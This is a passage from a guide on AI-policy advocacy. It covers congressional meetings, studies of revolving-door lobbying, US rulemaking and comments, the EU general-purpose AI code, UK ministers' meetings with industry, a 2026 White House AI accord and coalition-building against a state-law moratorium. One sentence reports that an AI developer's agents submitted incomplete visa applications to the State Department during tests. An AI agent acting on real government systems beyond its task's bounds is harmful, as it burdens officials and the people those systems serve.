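Kalil also knew that the administration was preparing to ask Congress for emergency money during the Ebola outbreak of the mid-2010s. He got funding included in the request for a DARPA method that might protect people against a new disease much faster than an ordinary vaccine could. He thought it might help with Ebola, but he mainly wanted it for later epidemics.

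His account has the usual weakness of a successful person's memoir, since nobody recorded the maxims that failed. He also had advantages that an outside advocate lacks. People come when the White House invites them to a meeting, and they probably answer its follow-up calls sooner. But his advice is more concrete than most advice about Washington, and a reader could try it within a week.

### Practice and keeping score

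In meetings with lawmakers, García Martínez relies on a feel for when she is losing someone's attention and which example will bring it back. She thinks only repetition develops this feel. She compares briefing lawmakers to tennis, where she still misses half her serves despite having read Andre Agassi's autobiography, watched matches and queued for Wimbledon. An acquaintance who was about to start his own campaign told her that studying political science hadn't prepared him for it at all.

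The comparison is a little too favorable to advocates, because a tennis player sees at once where the ball lands, while an advocate who misreads an aide may find out months later or never. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition should be trusted only where events follow regular patterns and people have had a good chance to learn them, which takes prompt and clear feedback. In a meeting, an advocate can quickly see whether she is holding people's attention, but she gets very little feedback on what the office will do next, so she has to create that feedback herself.

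An advocate can start with a debrief. If two people go to a meeting, each can separately write down what the official promised, what worried him and whom he said he would consult. Where their notes differ, one of them may have heard what they hoped to hear. The junior of the two can also learn by saying what she thought a remark meant before her colleague explains it. García Martínez's lesson about the MP's coffee came from such a debrief.

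An advocate can check her judgement by writing down predictions. Suppose that after each of ten meetings she records a 70% chance that the office will do what she asked by the agreed date, and three offices do. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Hers is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.37. Predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and predicting 30% would have scored 0.21. If 70% had been right and the offices decided independently, three or fewer would have done what she asked only about 1% of the time, so she is probably mistaking politeness for agreement.

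Groups can test their experts in the same way. Before a group emails 40 offices, a former staffer could pick the ten she thinks are most likely to help. If those ten are no more helpful than the rest, her knowledge of the offices is out of date or was always limited.

Simple arithmetic also helps in applying García Martínez's rule that a central message needs far more evidence against it than an example does. Her advisers warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", a prediction that a campaign can test quickly. If a third of those asked would sign, roughly the rate she reported in 2025, the chance that the first ten would all refuse is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%. Ten refusals would therefore have been good evidence that the advisers were right. Ten more people repeating the warning would have added much less, since they may have got it from one another. Her high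 bar makes less sense once the potential signatories themselves have answered. An advocate may still keep an unpopular message because she thinks it is true, but she should expect to lose support.

### Inside government

Working in an office is the surest way to learn how its members behave. Renaissance Philanthropy urges donors to fund congressional fellowships, train technical experts in policy work and record what officials know before they forget it. *Statecraft*, a newsletter of interviews with policymakers, began when Kalil suggested exit interviews with officials as soon as they were free to speak. He now runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which offers to design such fellowships for donors, so he isn't a neutral judge of their value. Interviews work well for recording facts that nobody has written down, but less well for capturing unspoken reactions, such as a look between two aides when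 someone is mentioned.

A group that can't wait for its own people to spend two years in Congress can hire someone who already has. Commercial clients do this on a large scale. Between 1998 and 2008, people with federal experience made up about 42% of the lobbyists at American lobbying firms and brought in 56% of the revenue.

### What clients pay former staff for

Clients who hire a former congressional aide as a lobbyist might be paying for her connections or for what she knows. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by studying lobbyists whose former bosses left Congress. When a senator leaves office, his former aide knows as much about policy and procedure as before, but her old boss no longer has a vote. The study matched lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 with staff records and found 88 lobbyists whose former boss left the Senate and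 145 whose former boss left the House. It measured how each lobbyist's revenue changed from her own usual level, so lasting differences in talent don't affect the result, and compared this with the change for former aides to members of the same party and chamber who stayed in office.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a senator fell by an average of 24% when that senator left. For the median former aide, that is about $182,000 a year. This isn't a loss of salary, because the figure counts the full value of every contract she worked on, including those shared with colleagues. Revenue didn't decline before the senator left, dropped sharply in the next half-year, and was still about 20% down three years later. The loss was 36% if the senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% if he sat on Appropriations. Lobbyists whose senators sat on neither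 committee had no detectable loss. The average effect for House members was also too small to distinguish from chance, although lobbyists tied to members of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee lost 35%.

A contact in power is worth money to a lobbyist. But the study doesn't fully separate the value of contacts from the value of know-how, because much know-how is about particular people. When a senator leaves office, a former aide can no longer use what she knows about which arguments moved him and which of his staff to call first. The three quarters of her revenue that remained could reflect either her grasp of procedure or her many other friends in Congress, since the study tracks only the tie to a former employer. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also don't claim to show that clients got better laws for their money.

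In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if she had given money to his campaigns, and as an expert if she worked on a narrow range of issues. When politicians moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to them tended to take up that committee's subjects. The overlap in new issues was between 17% and 77% higher for connected pairs, depending on the statistical controls. If a health lobbyist takes up defence because her contact has changed committees, she can't be selling her expertise in health.

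Expertise also mattered. Politicians were mostly connected to lobbyists from their own party, but about 26% of the specialists they were connected to came from the other party, compared with only 17% of the non-specialists. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians go to specialists for information, because in theory a politician learns more from two advisers with opposing biases than from two with the same bias. Clients still paid more for connections than for expertise. A contract report that listed a connected lobbyist was worth 8 to 10% more than a similar one without (roughly $5,000 to $6,300 on an average report of $63,200), while listing a specialist added 3 to 5% (roughly $1,900 to $3,200).

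Neither study measures knowledge of procedure. A lobbyist who knows exactly how spending bills are put together, and uses that knowledge for hospitals, airports and universities, would count as a non-specialist in Bertrand and colleagues' data. The political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas argue in *Revolving Door Lobbying* (2017) that this "process knowledge" is a large part of what former staff sell. They traced the careers of a large sample of registered lobbyists and point to former congressional staff who work for many kinds of client on many subjects. On this view, clients want someone who can warn them early and explain what a development means. This is plausible, and lobbyists in older surveys also rated knowledge above contacts, though they had an obvious reason to say so. But a lobbyist with powerful friends would also attract a wide range of clients, so the breadth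 of her work doesn't show whether they are paying for her knowledge or her contacts.

These results suggest that before hiring a former aide, a small advocacy group should find out which committees her old boss sits on and whether he is staying in Congress. An aide from a retiring senator's office may cost less and will still know how a markup works, and a number of such aides will be looking for jobs after the November 2026 elections. The group should also check the cooling-off rules, which typically bar senior congressional staff from lobbying their former colleagues for a year.

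### How hard it is to learn

In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe writes that newcomers can quickly learn to attend meetings without doing net harm, provided they stay calm, ask questions, listen and are reasonably polite. Their most likely mistake is to sound partisan, for example by comparing AI with global warming or Covid, but he says an average of four hours' training per person is enough to correct this. He also suggests hiring from both parties so that staff can check how a phrase will sound to people in their own party. He thinks advocates learn the rest through practice, as paediatricians do, rather than by publishing articles. Those who worry about their skill can begin in state or local politics, where there is less competition.

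Others think Washington is much harder on outsiders. The reader who challenged Wasil over committees in Orpheus and hath's dialogue said they did badly there because they lacked social skill. They advised people to visit first and ask those who work there to judge their personality before moving. They thought Congress had become expert at leading visitors through a maze, and that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. A commenter in the same discussion put the charisma required at around the 99th percentile, with a sense of humour close to a professional comedian's, but thought the field overestimated the difficulty because it could probably recruit a few such people.

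Nobody has offered data for the 99th percentile, and the four hours are Green-Lowe's own estimate. The two sides also mean different things by success. Four hours may well be enough to keep somebody from insulting a Republican, but it won't teach her whose objection ends a discussion. Wasil got his meetings as a newcomer, and García Martínez reports that colleagues with technical backgrounds are excellent at informing lawmakers. The citizen advocate in Camp and colleagues' study knew his legislature well, but his briefings had no detectable effect. People who do badly at this work seldom publish an account of it, so the published record is more encouraging than it should be. Kalil, who learned on the job, says he was lucky several times and that things could easily have gone differently.

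Most sociable, well-prepared people can probably learn to hold a useful first meeting within weeks, but learning to understand what is happening in a negotiation probably takes years or the help of a well-placed ally. If so, a group could send many ordinary members to first meetings and keep its few veterans for when offices start exchanging draft text.

### When insider knowledge is only lore

Before GPT-4, many people in AI governance believed they would look crazy if they talked to policymakers about extinction. In a comment on Orpheus and hath's dialogue, Wasil wrote that he couldn't tell how true this had been. The belief was hard to correct because people who held it avoided the subject and so never saw how officials would react. Wasil held his own meetings after ChatGPT had made AI a respectable worry, so they are weak evidence of what a staffer would have thought in 2021.

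Wasil also concluded that people overestimated how much was happening behind the scenes in Congress. A few semi-secret efforts were under way, but for the most part, he said, "I don't think anyone has the ball." A newcomer who hears that experienced people are handling things may hold back to protect a plan that doesn't exist. He found the Washington AI safety community too dismissive of new efforts in general. He accepted that clumsy newcomers could damage existing work, but he wanted insiders to give specific warnings, with examples of what had gone wrong before.

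Advocates' own records are difficult to check, because some of the work is secret and good relationships may take years to matter. Wasil suggests that a given contact might have only a 1 to 10% chance of ever becoming extremely relevant to AI rules. If an advocate has 20 such contacts, each with an independent 5% chance, there is a 36% chance that none of them ever will, even if cultivating them was sensible. An advocate who merely enjoys being well connected would look the same from outside. Wasil worries that the field will give money and power to people who gain influence and never use it. Another commenter knew of someone who was successfully building influence inside government but quit because the field had no requests ready.

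An advocate can test a warning by asking who objected, when, to which words, and what happened next. She can check a claim like "The committee's lawyer dropped a draft in 2024 because it gave the job to the Commerce Department" with a second person, but she can't check "Washington isn't ready for this" unless the speaker adds what being ready would look like. Waiting can be right, but anyone who advises it should be able to name the event that would end the wait. She can leave advice about small matters of style untested, such as García Martínez's advice to wear a suit and leave the chickpeas at home. A commenter replied to him that a staffer would remember the visitor with the chickpeas longer than 20 other visitors that week.

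Insiders are sometimes right, and a newcomer who ignores them can harm people who had no say in the decision. After Wasil's trip, rumours spread that he had acted on his own without regard for others, although he had asked for advice first. He says that if he did it again, he would write down his reasons, the people he had consulted and the risks he knew about, and circulate this before going. Critics could then object to a specific plan, and he could compare their objections with what happened in the meetings.

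## Influencing ministries, agencies and the drafters of rules

If Congress passed an audit law, agency officials would still have to settle details such as which auditors count as independent. A senator can support an audit rule because she or her voters like it, or because a colleague asked her to, but an official needs legal authority to write the rule and evidence for her choices, because a judge may later ask for both. An advocate who wants to help the official needs different documents from those that work in Congress, and usually has to get involved earlier.

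### From agenda to final rule

Most important US federal rules go through these stages.

| Stage | What the government does | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | An agency decides to write a rule, often because a law orders it to. Twice a year the government publishes a list of planned rules | Petition for a rule, or suggest one to the staff who would write it |
| Early drafting | Staff compare options and sometimes publish a request for information | Meet staff, supply data, answer the request |
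| White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) checks important drafts, normally for up to 90 days | Ask OIRA for a meeting, which it records in a public log |
| Proposed rule | The agency publishes its draft with reasons and takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days | Send a written comment |
| Revision | Staff sort the comments, answer the significant ones and change the text. OIRA reviews important rules again | Ask OIRA for another meeting |
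| Final rule | The agency publishes the rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later | Sue, or ask Congress to overturn it |

Export controls are largely exempt from the public comment stage, so the Commerce Department was able to issue worldwide limits on AI chip exports in January 2025 without publishing a draft first. In May it announced that it would withdraw the limits.

A rule also depends on its legal basis. In September 2024 the same department proposed that developers training very large models report to it every quarter on their plans and safety tests. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and President Biden's executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the proposal stalled, which no comment on its details could have prevented.

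Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024, and Booth counts this among the changes that will affect AI regulation. The change matters even to advocates who are still drafting a bill, because a judge can substitute her own view of what "independent" means if the bill says only "independent audit". The agency has a much stronger claim to settle the question if the bill says "independent, as the Office shall define by rule".

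### Why early contact can matter more than the comment

By the time an agency publishes a draft, its staff have compared the options and cleared the text with their lawyers and the White House. They don't want to start again, and the law discourages it. Courts expect a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that people have had a fair chance to comment on it. Suppose the agency proposes one audit before each release, and a commenter wants auditors to work inside the company all year. Officials who liked the idea would probably have to publish a second proposal and take comments again.

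Companies lobby agencies before they publish proposed rules. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, examined 90 US Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published each proposal, industry had an average of about 84 recorded informal contacts with it, while public interest groups had fewer than one. Kimberly Krawiec found a similar imbalance in the early work on the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account. More than nine in ten of the agencies' logged meetings were with financial firms, their trade associations or their lawyers. Members of the public sent thousands of letters, but most were copies of a few forms.

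Some contact between agencies and companies is unavoidable, and contact alone isn't influence. A factory knows what its filters cost, and an AI developer knows how long it can delay a release. But an agency that hears only from companies will have only their figures when it chooses between options. Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist who surveyed participants in federal rulemaking, found in 2012 that informal lobbying before a proposal helped groups get subjects onto an agency's agenda and also keep them off it, in which case there is no draft for anyone to comment on.

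### A comment that officials can use

Suppose the audit law has passed, and the agency's draft rule counts an auditor as independent if it owns no shares in the developer. The advocate thinks this is too weak, because a firm that earns millions advising the developer would still qualify. If she writes only that the rule is a gift to industry and should be stronger, an official might agree but would have no reason to cite for changing it.

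A more useful comment would start with the legal basis, citing the section that lets the agency define "independent" and the law's stated purpose of finding faults that developers miss. The advocate would then show that enough auditors exist. She has identified 12 firms able to do the work, but seven of them sell consulting to developers, which leaves five. If each has two teams and an audit takes six weeks, a team can finish about eight a year and the five firms about 80. The agency expects 30 releases a year, so the stricter definition is workable. She would include her sources, since the companies will check them.

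Finally, she supplies replacement wording. It takes the two-year ban on other payments from her draft bill and adds it after the agency's clause about shares. As a fallback, she proposes letting the agency grant a one-year exemption if a developer can show that no qualified auditor is available. The official can now copy her wording, cite the figures and answer the most likely objection.

A judge may also read the comment later. If the agency ignores a significant objection, a court can send the rule back. Judges often refuse to hear arguments that nobody raised during the comment period, so industry lawyers write their comments with a possible lawsuit in mind.

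#### Whose comments change rules

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether agencies listen to some commenters more than others. They collected over 30 rules that agencies in the Departments of Labor and Transportation issued between 1994 and 2001, along with almost 1,700 comments on them. They coded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation, and whether the final rule had moved in that direction from the draft. Final rules tended to move towards what business commenters had asked for, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Other commenters had no detectable influence.

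Few people outside the industry were paying attention to most of these rules, so the result may not carry over to a high-profile fight about AI. The study also can't separate the effect of who sent a comment from the effect of how good it was. Businesses can afford engineers and lawyers to write their comments, and an agency might also respond to an equally technical comment from a charity. Because the researchers started from the published draft, they would have missed anything businesses had already won in private.

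Commenters seem to have more influence when they agree. In *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (2012), David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee surveyed organisations that had lobbied on federal rules and compared their answers with the changes agencies made. Agencies were more likely to change a rule when the groups lobbying them agreed on what they wanted. Groups may find it easier to agree on modest changes that an agency would have made anyway, which would make agreement look more influential than it is. Still, the advocate can easily send her sentence to six other groups two weeks before the deadline, so that officials don't receive seven different definitions of "independent".

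The number of comments matters less. In a mass comment campaign, an organisation asks its supporters to send an agency the same or similar letters. *Lost in the Flood?* (2022), by Steven Balla and colleagues, compared the Environmental Protection Agency's treatment of these campaigns with its treatment of other comments. Officials acknowledged the campaigns but were generally less responsive to them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and still repealed them. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

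Mass letters may still impress a member of Congress or a journalist, who cares how many people are angry, but an official writing a rule mainly wants to know whether those people are right. In early 2025 the White House received over 10,000 comments on its planned AI Action Plan, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026). Because the comments responded to a request for information rather than a proposed rule, officials had no duty to answer them.

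### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union had people who were neither legislators nor officials draft one of its most important AI texts, the code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act describes in broad terms the duties of companies that provide these models, and the heavier duties of those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act required the Commission's new AI Office to help produce a code with the details by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply. Signing would be voluntary, but a company that signed and followed the code would have a recognised way to show that it was obeying the law. Companies that refused would have to convince the AI Office by other means.

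The AI Office invited applications to take part in July 2024, and almost 1,000 people and organisations joined the opening session on 30 September. The office appointed 13 independent experts to draft the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on governance.

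Each round worked in much the same way. The experts published a draft, participants sent written comments and discussed it in working-group meetings, and the experts rewrote it.

| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | An outline, with large-scale discrimination on its list of systemic risks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | More detailed commitments, with indicators for judging whether a company had met them |
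| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | A shorter text. Companies had to assess four kinds of risk, and others moved to a list for them to consider |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | The same four risks, plus a required process for identifying others |

The four risks were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the experts published the second draft three weeks after comments closed. With hundreds of participants writing in, the experts probably found a comment easier to use if it supplied a replacement sentence.

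Companies that make general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a similar group, argued in April 2025 that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access. They said civil society groups were limited to written comments and crowded online meetings, where participants typed questions and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to these companies, and it promised to share the minutes with all participants. That is a reason to consult the companies closely, but participants who only see minutes afterwards can't answer a company's claim while the chairs are still considering it.

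The third draft drew the sharpest protests. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that it let companies treat risks to fundamental rights and democracy as optional. The final code partly addressed this objection by requiring companies to consider such risks when they look for risks beyond the four it specifies.

There is little evidence that the workshops led to the shorter list. Several of the experts had worked on catastrophic risk for years, and the four risks left on the list are close to that field's main concerns. Companies also didn't get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it went beyond the Act, and the Commission declined a request from dozens of European firms to delay the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

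Outside evaluation remained a requirement, with exceptions. A signatory must have independent evaluators assess a model with systemic risk unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or the signatory has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception resembles the advocate's fallback clause, and how much it matters will depend on how many competent evaluators exist.

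For people worried about frontier AI, applying to be one of the 13 was probably the most influential step in the whole process, and a better opportunity than spending that summer perfecting a comment.

### Ministers' diaries in Britain

In Britain, ministers decide what most AI bills and regulations contain, so access to them is especially valuable. According to a 2026 post co-written by lgonza, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry from October 2024 to December 2025. Industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), while ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments.

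The two writers belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose these ties and say that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. They also conclude that ControlAI deserves more money, so a lopsided count of its opponents' meetings helps their case.

They went through ministers' published meetings and the register of consultant lobbyists and picked out the entries about AI. The ratio comes from 350 DSIT meetings, 314 of them with industry, which leaves 36 with others (314 ÷ 36 = 8.7). But elsewhere the post gives a total of 28 for all non-industry voices at the department, which would make the ratio 11.2 to 1. The post also says the figures cover the same sixteen months as ControlAI's campaign, though the releases it used span fifteen months and end well before May 2026, the date of the campaign total it reports.

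DSIT's *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings with external organisations* is public and lists ministers' meetings by quarter, up to March 2026. Each entry gives the minister, the date, the guests and a short description, but doesn't label guests as "AI" or "industry", so anyone who repeats the count has to classify them. On 11 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state, met the heads of two AI companies, ElevenLabs and Synthesia, together, which could be counted as one meeting or as two companies. The same day he met Meredith Whittaker of Signal, a messaging service run by a non-profit. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) includes Signal in a list of technology firms that Kyle met, but Whittaker is one of the AI industry's best-known critics.

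Group meetings can greatly inflate an organisation's meeting count, even though a seat at a round table is worth much less than an hour alone with the minister. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025) found 2,480 meetings at the business department over six quarters, involving 7,392 individuals and organisations, or about three for each meeting. One of its tables lists 25 meetings for the bank NatWest, only two of them one to one.

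A separate count suggests that 530 meetings in fifteen months for more than 50 organisations is believable. Democracy for Sale's *"Shocking" scale of Big Tech's influence over Labour* reports that ministers held 90 meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024. At that pace, those five companies alone would have had 225 meetings in fifteen months, although not all of the 90 were about AI. A minister, Baroness Jones, called it unfair and unfounded to say that the government only ever listens to big technology companies. The figures are compatible with her reply, since they show a large majority rather than exclusive access.

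Ministers' diaries also leave out much of companies' contact with government, because they exclude meetings held only with officials, who usually write the first draft of rules. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) found at least eight meetings between DSIT officials and Google in the last quarter of 2024.

Industry seems to have had far more meetings with ministers than anyone else, by roughly nine to one at DSIT, though the exact figure is uncertain. It is harder to say how much influence these meetings involved. For example, Kyle met Anthropic on 13 February 2025 to sign an agreement whose terms other people had presumably already settled. As lgonza and the co-writer acknowledge, ControlAI mostly chose to approach backbenchers, so its single ministerial meeting doesn't show that ministers turned it away.

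An advocate can use these records to prepare. In April 2025 somebody sent DSIT a freedom of information request about Kyle's meetings with technology companies. Eight weeks later DSIT (2025) released part of the material, including a briefing for his meeting with Nick Clegg, then of Meta. Such briefings can show what officials expected a company to ask for. The advocate also needs to know which department to write to, because the government has since abolished DSIT and split its work among three departments, according to its page on the former *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. By September 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, belonged to both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department, according to the address on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

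### The White House Accord

The European code took more than nine months and three public drafts. In September 2026, the US president and six companies agreed on a text covering some of the same subjects in about a week, without a public draft.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, began thinking about the pledge during a state dinner for China's president. In NDTV's retelling, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed worries about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, about principles the large companies could accept. He circulated a draft to other executives, and Huang helped bring companies in. On 29 September Trump signed the White House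 Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but didn't sign.

The voluntary one-page accord commits the companies to internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. The accord allows that "over time" it may make sense to turn the steps into law. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

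Before the signing, outsiders had few ways to influence the draft. It was not published for comment, and no official had a duty to reply to them. Groups could write to the president, as some conservative organisations did. Otherwise, they needed to know Johnson, one of the executives or someone on their staff, and to have wording ready when the draft circulated. A safety researcher employed by one of the six companies probably had a better chance of changing a sentence than any advocacy group in Washington.

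Advocates gained another route on 4 October, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But it has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It can recommend rules but can't issue them, so nobody who submits comments to it has the legal right to a response that they would have in a rulemaking.

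The task force first met on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists who leads each area, which provides most of a stakeholder map. Emil Michael of the Defense Department leads on incident reporting, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office on critical infrastructure, and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the group implementing the Accord.

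Incident reporting was the subject most open to influence in October. Clayton was considering making it compulsory after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). An advocate could have sent Clayton a one-page draft defining an incident and specifying who must report it and within how many hours.

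On 3 December task force members met the signatories again. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House listed only officials and the six companies as present. The dates make the Accord easier to check, since each company should have an auditor by 1 January. They also allowed each company to choose its auditor before any public body had defined "independent".

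An advocate who had no way into the White House in September could still take her two-year rule on consulting fees to Sacramento, where officials will have to decide which AI auditors qualify. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that California has just passed laws setting up a process to validate these auditors, and that the FRONTIER Act in Congress also provides for independent evaluation. The firm adds that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development, and that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise similar concerns.

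## Building a coalition and keeping it together

Suppose the audit bill has reached its Senate committee and depends on two undecided senators. One listens to the sheriffs in her state, and the other listens to small software firms in his. The advocate has no standing with either. She could spend years earning it, or look for organisations that already have it and would benefit from the bill. If those organisations coordinate on a shared request while keeping their separate aims, they form a coalition.

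### From the map to an agreement

The advocate begins by identifying what the bill lacks, which her stakeholder map should show. A bill may lack votes, technical expertise, supporters in the right states, or anyone whom one of the parties trusts. Hers lacks someone each of the two senators will listen to, and someone who can say from experience that outside audits work. AI safety groups will be the easiest partners to recruit, since their staff are already her friends, but they will add the least because they fill neither gap.

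Suppose an advocate thinks each of two senators has a 20% chance of voting yes. If the bill needs both votes and they are independent, it has a 4% chance of passing. If an endorsement from the sheriffs' association raised the first senator's chance to 60%, the bill's chance would rise to 12%. If ten more safety groups joined the coalition and raised each senator's chance to 22%, the bill's chance would rise to just under 5%.

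Next she recruits groups to fill the gaps in the coalition. The sheriffs probably have no view on frontier AI, but they often meet people who have lost their savings to phone scams that use cloned voices. If the audits would test for that kind of misuse, she can show the sheriffs the relevant clause. She asks what else they want, what they have already promised to others, and which of their members would dislike being allied with the rest of the coalition.

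The partners then write their shared request in one sentence, and each separately lists its red lines, the changes to the text that would make it withdraw. The software firms might reject any duty on developers with revenue below $500 million, while a consumer group might reject any exemption based on size. They can't both stay, and it is much better to learn this in the first week than the night before the markup.

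The partners also settle who speaks, who signs and who negotiates. If a senator listens to sheriffs, a sheriff should talk to that senator. An organisation's name goes on a document only after a specific person there has approved the final wording. The negotiator needs permission to accept changes inside the red lines without asking everyone again, because the committee may allow only an hour to respond. If 20 partners each had an independent 90% chance of replying in time, there would be only a 12% chance that all 20 did. The partners can agree that anyone who hasn't replied by a set hour consents to small changes, but that a change touching a red line needs explicit approval.

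Finally, coalition partners plan for a split, because sooner or later somebody will offer one of them what it wants in exchange for leaving. They can promise to warn each other a day before telling the press that they are leaving, and decide in advance whether the rest would carry on. No promise will keep a partner in the coalition once it has everything it came for, so the others need to know what each partner wants.

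### Letters, working coalitions and parallel campaigns

A lot of what people call a coalition is only a sign-on letter, a public letter to decision makers that many organisations or people sign. Signers have to agree with a page of text once. The letter shows how broad the support is, but it doesn't commit the signers to working together afterwards.

Members of a working coalition meet regularly, share what they hear from legislators' offices, divide up the visits and draft together. They can respond to new legislative text within hours, but this takes staff time and a lot of trust. Groups that run parallel campaigns pursue the same result separately, with few or no calls between them. This suits partners whose members would be embarrassed by each other, but such groups can't negotiate together or correct each other's mistakes.

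A few alliances become separate organisations. The Alliance for a Better Future, which Fox News profiled at its launch, brought conservative family groups together in one organisation with its own chief executive. Its policy council includes people from the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, and it planned to spend at least $10 million in its launch year.

### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

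In the summer of 2025, opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws used letters, joint work and parallel campaigns at the same time. In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed that Congress stop states from regulating AI while it worked out national rules. Supporters argued that companies couldn't comply with 50 sets of laws. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban into a 940-page budget bill. The Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority, but the ban on its own would in practice have needed 60 votes.

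The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of budget reconciliation bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban on state AI laws a condition of federal broadband money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Groups warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of $500 million in new money. This gave people who wanted faster internet a reason to oppose the ban, even if they had never thought about AI.

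Opponents of the proposed ban on state AI laws had very different reasons. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, says her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from some uses of AI. The ban would have undone it, and the legislature wouldn't meet again for two years. Seventeen Republican governors wrote that they supported President Trump's bill but not the loss of their states' powers. Musicians in Tennessee wanted to keep the ELVIS Act, a state law against AI copies of their voices. Many conservatives distrusted large technology companies, which they accused of silencing them on social media. AI safety groups wanted states to be able to regulate frontier models, since Congress wasn't doing so.

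The opposition to the AI moratorium was unusually broad. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists opponents from the Heritage Foundation on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, along with 40 state attorneys general. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office puts the number of attorneys general at 37 in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. Demand Progress, a technology policy group, organised more than 140 civil society groups against the moratorium, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

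#### The weekend compromise

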